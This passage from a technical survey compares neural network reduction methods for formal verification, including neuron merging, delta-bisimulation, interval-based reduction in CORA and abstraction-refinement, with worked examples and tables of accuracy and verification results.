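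Chau and colleagues also ran LiNNA on the neurons' weights instead of their values, to compare the two kinds of information on a 5×100 MNIST network. This version was less accurate than bisimulation when few neurons were removed and more accurate when many were. Both of these methods were generally less accurate than DeepAbstract and the normal version of LiNNA. DeepAbstract keeps one representative per group, just as bisimulation does, so its higher accuracy can't come from linear combinations. Much of LiNNA's advantage therefore probably comes from using values.

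The comparison favours methods based on values because the test images resemble the sample images. Verification covers a whole set X, including images unlike any in the sample, so counting how many proofs carry over might rank the methods differently. Chau and colleagues note that similar weights can support guarantees for any input, while relying on similar values assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones.

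In practice, the guarantee from weights is very weak unless δ is tiny. Chau and colleagues report how many neurons they removed but not the values of δ. The earlier example network has four layers of 100 neurons after the input and weights of at most 0.1. Even with a δ of 0.01, its repaired error bound is about 1,500, which is too large to be useful because no neuron in the original network has a value above 1.

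### A sudden drop in accuracy

Boldi and colleagues set a tolerance ε on the weights and let their greedy algorithm find the groups. They tested three trained classifiers:

- LeNet-300-100, a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons
- a small convolutional network for MNIST, similar to LeNet-5
- a version of VGG16 for CIFAR-10, with about a ninth as many parameters as the VGGNet-16 in the verification competition

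In the convolutional networks, the units that merge are mostly whole channels. Boldi and colleagues did not retrain the networks after merging.

| Network | Tolerance ε | Units kept | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0 | 400 | 267,000 | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 305 | 210,000 | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 169 | 121,000 | 79.6% |
| LeNet-5 type | 0 | 176 | 80,200 | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 166 | 74,700 | 98.89% |
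| | 0.5 | 18 | 2,100 | 14.7% |
| VGG16 | 0 | 5,248 | 15.25 million | 94.16% |
| | 0.30 | 3,610 | 8.38 million | 91.53% |
| | 0.35 | 3,233 | 6.75 million | 90.18% |
| | 0.40 | 2,493 | 4.32 million | 10.0% |

The networks keep all their units in the rows with zero tolerance, but Boldi and colleagues don't say whether they ran the algorithm at this setting or entered the figures for the uncompressed networks. If these rows are baselines, they are not experimental evidence that trained networks have no units that can be merged exactly. Finding no such units would still be expected, because exact merging has to start from two units with identical incoming weights.

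Merging removed almost a quarter of LeNet-300-100's units, and accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points, a net loss of 23 correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The number of images whose label changed may be higher, since merging can also correct some mistakes. In VGG16, merging removed 38 percent of the units and more than half of the parameters before accuracy collapsed, but accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points by then. Its final accuracy was 10 percent, no better than guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

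In all three networks, accuracy dropped suddenly at a tolerance between 0.35 and 0.5. Boldi and colleagues attribute this to their worst-case criterion, not to the networks. Their algorithm puts as many units in each group as the tolerance allows. They report that accuracy falls gradually under other rules, which form tighter groups and use averages as representatives but give no guarantee on the weights. This may partly explain why Chau and colleagues could remove 55 percent of the neurons by bisimulation in their experiments, although their networks were also wider.

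The way Boldi and colleagues scale the tolerance suggests another reason. They divide all distances in a layer by the median distance between two units' incoming weights. Two units at the median distance are then 1 apart and each 0.5 from their average, so at ε = 0.5 half of all pairs in the layer are close enough to merge. If most distances are near the median, as is common when each unit has hundreds of incoming weights, very few pairs can merge at a much lower tolerance and most can merge at a slightly higher one.

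### What the tolerance certifies

A tolerance ε on the distance to a group's centre also implies a value of δ. Without the scaling, each member is within ε · s of the centre in total. Two members therefore differ by at most 2 · ε · s in total, and so by at most that much in any single pre-sum or bias. The groups in that layer therefore satisfy Prabhakar's conditions with δ = 2 · ε · s.

Suppose a layer receives weights from 100 groups and s is 10, so two typical neurons differ by about 0.1 per weight. With ε = 0.4, two members of a group can differ by up to 8 in total. If that difference is spread evenly over 100 pre-sums and a bias, each differs by only about 0.08. But the whole difference could be in one pre-sum, so the smallest δ that is certain to be large enough is 8.

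Conversely, a group that satisfies Prabhakar's conditions has a centre whose pre-sums and bias are each within δ/2 of every member's. With p groups in the previous layer, the total distance from the centre to any member is at most (p + 1) · δ/2. In the same layer, δ = 0.08 would guarantee a total of at most 4.04, or ε = 0.404 after scaling.

Limiting the total difference gives a tighter error bound for one layer than converting ε to δ first. If no merged neuron in the previous layer has a value above 1, the weight and bias differences change a neuron's weighted sum by at most ε · s, which is 4 in this example. With δ = 8, the earlier formula gives a bound of 100 · 8 + 8 = 808. Even an error of 4 is large compared with values of at most 1, and later layers can amplify it.

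Boldi and colleagues call their results certified, which here means that every group respects the tolerance on weights. They give no bound on the outputs. VGG16 meets this certificate both at a tolerance of 0.35, where it labels 90 percent of the images correctly, and at 0.40, where it does no better than guessing.

### Whether training makes neurons alike

These experiments show that trained networks contain many neurons that can be merged with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that training makes neurons more alike. Showing that would require comparing the same networks before and after training, which neither group did.

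There is a theoretical reason why neurons that are already identical stay identical. Take two neurons in

y = c₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + c₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

Training changes a neuron's incoming weights w by an amount proportional to its outgoing weights c. If two neurons have w₁ = w₂ and c₁ = c₂, they receive the same change at every step and remain equal. This holds even when training examples are chosen at random, because both neurons process the same examples. If only the incoming weights are equal, the neurons can become different during training.

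*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) studies how nearly identical parts of a network change during training. If training pulls them together strongly enough to outweigh its random fluctuations, they are likely to stay close. The paper bounds the probability that two such parts ever get more than a distance r from exact equality. In the simplest case, the bound is their starting distance divided by r, so two parts that start at a distance of 0.01 have at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 0.1. The result applies only where this pull exists, and training can also push similar neurons apart.

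Neurons that move towards each other during training may never become exactly equal. Suppose each training step changes a weight w to w − η · (w − 1), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, the weights 0.8 and 1.2 become 0.9 and 1.1, then 0.95 and 1.05. Their difference halves at every step but never reaches zero. With η = 1, both weights become 1 after one step. Delta-bisimulation could merge the neurons with either learning rate, but exact bisimulation could merge them only with η = 1.

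A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a more general result of this kind. Below a critical learning rate, training preserves the topological structure of a network's neurons, so distinct neurons can't become identical. Above that rate, the structure can become coarser and the network can lose capacity.

Neurons can also be merged during training. In *The role of fibration symmetries in geometric deep learning*, Velarde, Parra and colleagues (2026) use symmetries between nodes to compress networks, and report that this makes both training and later use more efficient. According to Boldi and colleagues, that method looks for nodes with similar activity, as DeepAbstract and LiNNA do. In a follow-up, Velarde, Parra, Hashemi and Makse instead compare incoming weights and study how near-symmetries emerge during training. Boldi and colleagues merged neurons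 only after training, so they warn against comparing their results with those of the first paper. Merging during training lets the remaining weights adjust.

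## Reductions that enclose the error in intervals

The merging experiments on image classifiers did not bound the output error, and measuring it afterwards can take as long as verifying the original network. Another approach bounds the error while building the reduced network. It replaces each removed neuron with an interval containing every value the neuron could have had, so the reduced network gives a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. If that set always contains the original's output, verification researchers call the reduced network an over-approximation, and a safety proof for it also holds for the original.

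### Replacing nearly constant neurons

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, observe that many neurons' values hardly change over the small input sets used in robustness questions. A sigmoid neuron, for example, stays close to 1 whenever its weighted sum is large. Their method removes neurons whose values stay within a tolerance δ of some common value for all inputs in X, and adds their contribution to the biases of the next layer. Here δ limits the neurons' values, not their weights.

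In the following network, let x range from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1x + 2), h₂ = ReLU(0.2x + 1.9), h₃ = ReLU(x)

y = 3h₁ − h₂ + h₃

The value of h₁ stays between 2 and 2.1, and that of h₂ between 1.9 and 2.1, so both stay within 0.1 of 2. Together they contribute at least 3 · 2 − 2.1 = 3.9 to the output and at most 3 · 2.1 − 1.9 = 4.4. The reduced network is

y = h₃ + [3.9, 4.4]

At x = 1, the reduced network allows any output from 4.9 to 5.4, and the original gives 5.2. Over all of X, the reduced network's outputs range from 3.9 to 5.4 and the original's from 4.1 to 5.2. A verifier can therefore use the reduced network to prove that the original's output y never exceeds 5.5. It cannot prove that y never exceeds 5.3, although this is also true, because the interval does not capture that h₁ and h₂ rise together.

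The common value 2 doesn't appear in the result, so the removed neurons need not resemble each other as long as each is nearly constant. If two neurons are exact duplicates whose values range from 0 to 10, bisimulation merges them without any error, but this method keeps both unless the tolerance is at least 5.

### Why the original's output stays inside the set

For any input in X, the weighted sum of each neuron in the layer after a removal has two parts in the original network, one from the neurons that remain and one from those removed. Interval propagation never gives a range that is too narrow, so the removed neurons' part lies inside the interval added to the bias. The original sum is therefore one of the sums that the reduced network allows.

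Applying the activation function to all the allowed sums gives a set that includes the original neuron's value. The same argument applies to the next layer, because the program computes that layer's intervals from the enlarged sets. The set at the output layer therefore includes the original network's output.

The argument only requires that the program can enclose the values of the activation function, so it covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

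### Reducing the network during verification

Ladner and Althoff built the method into CORA, a verification tool that describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a shape formed by adding line segments, and unlike a list of intervals, it can record how neurons vary together. Because zonotopes take a lot of computation in wide layers, CORA first bounds the next layer's values with intervals, removes the nearly constant neurons, and computes a zonotope only for the rest. Bounding the error this way takes far less computation than analysing a joint network of the original and its copy.

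The program also chooses the tolerance. It starts by keeping only a small share of the neurons and finds a matching tolerance by binary search. If the proof fails, it keeps a larger share and tries again, until the proof succeeds or the program is back at the original network.

For fully connected networks, the program usually looks for neurons with outputs near the values where the activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. For convolutional networks, it accepts neurons with outputs near any value, because large areas of an image often have similar colours. In a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, 21 groups covered all 3,072 pixel values when each pixel value could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

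### How many neurons and proofs remained

Ladner and Althoff used 100 correctly classified images in each image experiment. On three MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, they kept 5 to 15 percent of the neurons and still verified every image for pixel changes of up to 0.01.

They also varied the tolerance on two MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.005, the results were as follows, with proofs as a percentage of those possible on the original:

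| Tolerance on values | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: proofs | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

Making the tolerance a thousand times smaller barely changed how many neurons remained in the ReLU network. Most of the removed neurons were always off, so removing them is exact on X regardless of the tolerance. The intervals made a substantial difference only in the sigmoid network.

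The size of the input set X matters more for the ReLU network. With a tolerance of 0.005, the reduction kept 29 percent of its neurons when pixels could change by up to 0.001 and 56 percent when they could change by up to 0.005, because fewer neurons stay nearly constant over a larger input set.

Verification time fell roughly in line with the share of neurons kept. Compressing the input image as well gave the largest reported drop, from an average of 4.59 seconds to 0.78 for a convolutional MNIST network. This compression left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs.

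On an ACAS Xu property, the reduced network kept 61 percent of the neurons, and the time, including the reduction, fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. This 43 percent saving is larger than the 19 percent from Xiang and Shao's copies, but it comes from a single example, while theirs covers 27 networks.

### An earlier method with refinement

In 2019, Elboher and colleagues had already built the reduced ReLU networks mentioned earlier, whose single output is never lower than the original's.

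Before merging neurons, the method replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. The copies have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing weights among themselves, so the network's output doesn't change. A copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either never lowers the network's output or never raises it. Two copies can merge only if their outgoing weights have the same sign and they affect the output in the same direction.

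The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of its members' outgoing weights, as in bisimulation. Each incoming weight is the largest among the members if raising the neuron's value raises the output, and the smallest if it lowers the output. Both choices can only increase the output.

The earlier network N(x) = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x) needs no copies, and merging all three neurons gives 3 · ReLU(1.2x), or 3.6x for positive x. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that N never exceeds 3.4 for inputs from 0 to 1. The refinement loop works as follows:

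1. The verifier finds that the reduced network outputs 3.6 at x = 1, which violates the claim.
2. The program runs the original on x = 1 and gets 3.0. The violation is spurious, meaning that it occurs only in the reduced network.
3. For each original neuron, the program multiplies its difference in incoming weight from the merged neuron by its difference in value. The results are 0.16, 0.04 and 0, so it splits off the first neuron.
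4. The new network is ReLU(0.8x) + 2 · ReLU(1.2x), or 3.2x, and the verifier proves the claim.

If the original network had also violated the claim in the second step, the program would have reported a real violation. The loop must end if each call to the verifier ends, because repeated splitting eventually restores the original network.

The merging rule assumes that the values entering a merged neuron are never negative. ReLU ensures this in later layers but not in the first hidden layer. The paper's lemma omits this assumption. For example, the rule turns ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x) into 2 · ReLU(−x). At x = −1, the original gives 3 and the supposed over-approximation gives 2. Shifting the inputs to be non-negative and adjusting the biases to match avoids the problem.

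The method works only for networks with one output because "never lower" compares two numbers. To check a property of several outputs, an engineer has to add neurons that encode it into a single output. For instance, to check whether y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃, Elboher and colleagues add an output ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and check whether it can exceed zero. A different property needs a different encoding and usually a new reduced network.

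They tested the method on ACAS Xu with the verifier Marabou and a limit of 20 hours per question. It settled 58 of 90 safety questions, compared with 35 for Marabou alone. The reduced networks used to settle them had 385 neurons on average, more than the original's 310, because the method had first enlarged the network by copying neurons. Of 900 robustness questions, the method settled 805, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. On the questions that both settled, the method reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

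Always rounding weights in the same direction can make the reduced network very inaccurate. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on one input, the reduced network outputs 6, and a refined version still outputs 1. In *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), the program can also delete neurons, and it chooses the refinement steps that restore the most accuracy.

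### Work since 2025

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) combines Ladner and Althoff's intervals with a refinement loop to explain classifications. The method looks for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the label under any permitted change to the others. Finding a set from which no pixel can be dropped takes at least one verification query per pixel, so small speedups per query add up.

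The average time fell by 41 percent on MNIST, 36 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on traffic signs. If the method runs to the end, it finds the same explanation as a search on the original network.

Most verifiers expect single numbers as biases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes replacing each bias interval with an extra input that ranges over the interval and connects to the neuron with weight 1. The paper's example shows why it is useful to check such reductions independently. Its formula gives a bias interval from −0.55 to −0.45, but the version prepared for the verifier uses −0.05 to 0.45. On one input, the reduced network would then allow outputs from 0.65 to 1.15, while the original network outputs 0.2.

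In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) convert convolutional and pooling layers into fully connected ones, then remove neurons while bounding the resulting error. Hybrid zonotopes can also describe non-convex sets, so when no neurons are removed, their method can compute the exact reachable set of a ReLU network.

None of the thirteen tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition mentions neuron merging, which suggests that it has not become a standard part of leading verifiers. The description of CORA, which came sixth, lists zonotopes, splitting and a procedure that narrows down the unsafe inputs. Refinement is still used in another form. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples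 to decide where a verifier should split the problem into cases, without first reducing the network.

### Comparison with delta-bisimulation

In the example with h₁, h₂ and h₃, the weights and biases of h₁ and h₂ differ by 0.1, so delta-bisimulation can merge them with δ = 0.1. With h₁ as the representative, the reduced network is

y = 2 · ReLU(0.1x + 2) + h₃

For inputs from 0 to 1, its output is 4 + 1.2x, which is never more than 0.1 from the original's. Its maximum is 5.2, so adding a margin of e = 0.1 proves that the original never exceeds 5.3, which could not be proved with the interval version. But the layer-by-layer bound gives e = 2.32, which is only enough to prove limits of 7.52 or more. The interval version is enough to prove any limit of 5.4 or more, without a separate calculation of e.

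The interval version is valid only for inputs in X. At x = 10, which is outside X, it allows outputs from 13.9 to 14.4, while the original network gives 15.1. A delta-bisimilar network doesn't depend on X, but its error bound usually does. Elboher and colleagues' reduction covers all non-negative inputs.

Intervals that enclose weights instead of values can cover unbounded inputs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal introduced this approach in 2019. If the first two neurons of N merge into one with an incoming weight anywhere from 0.8 to 1, the output lies between 2.8x and 3.2x. This range contains 3x for every positive x, but it widens as x grows. An extra input can't replace such an interval, because the unknown weight multiplies a value that also varies.

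A safety proof on an enclosing network carries over to the original network without a margin, while a proof that relies on delta-bisimulation needs the margin e. Likewise, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) requires a separate margin to transfer robustness from a pruned network to the original.

A violation on an enclosing network generally does not carry over to the original, because the original may not produce the unsafe output. It does carry over if every output allowed for that input is unsafe. At x = 1, the interval version allows only outputs from 4.9 to 5.4, so the original must violate "y never exceeds 4.8". Elboher and colleagues' network gives no lower limit on the original's output, so their program always has to run the original to check a violation. With delta-bisimulation, a violation carries over if the output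 exceeds the limit by more than e.

An engineer can use the same interval version to check any property of the outputs on X or on any subset of X. A new image normally needs a new reduction. In a simulation of a quadrotor holding its altitude, Ladner and Althoff built the reduced controller for a set 1.5 times as large as the current one. They could then use it for 60 percent of the remaining evaluations, and returned to the original controller whenever the states left the larger set.

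A delta-bisimilar network stays the same when the property or X changes, though e may need recalculating. It has no extra inputs or interval biases, so any verifier that supports the original's layers and activation functions can read it. It also returns one output for each input instead of a range, so it can be used in place of the original.
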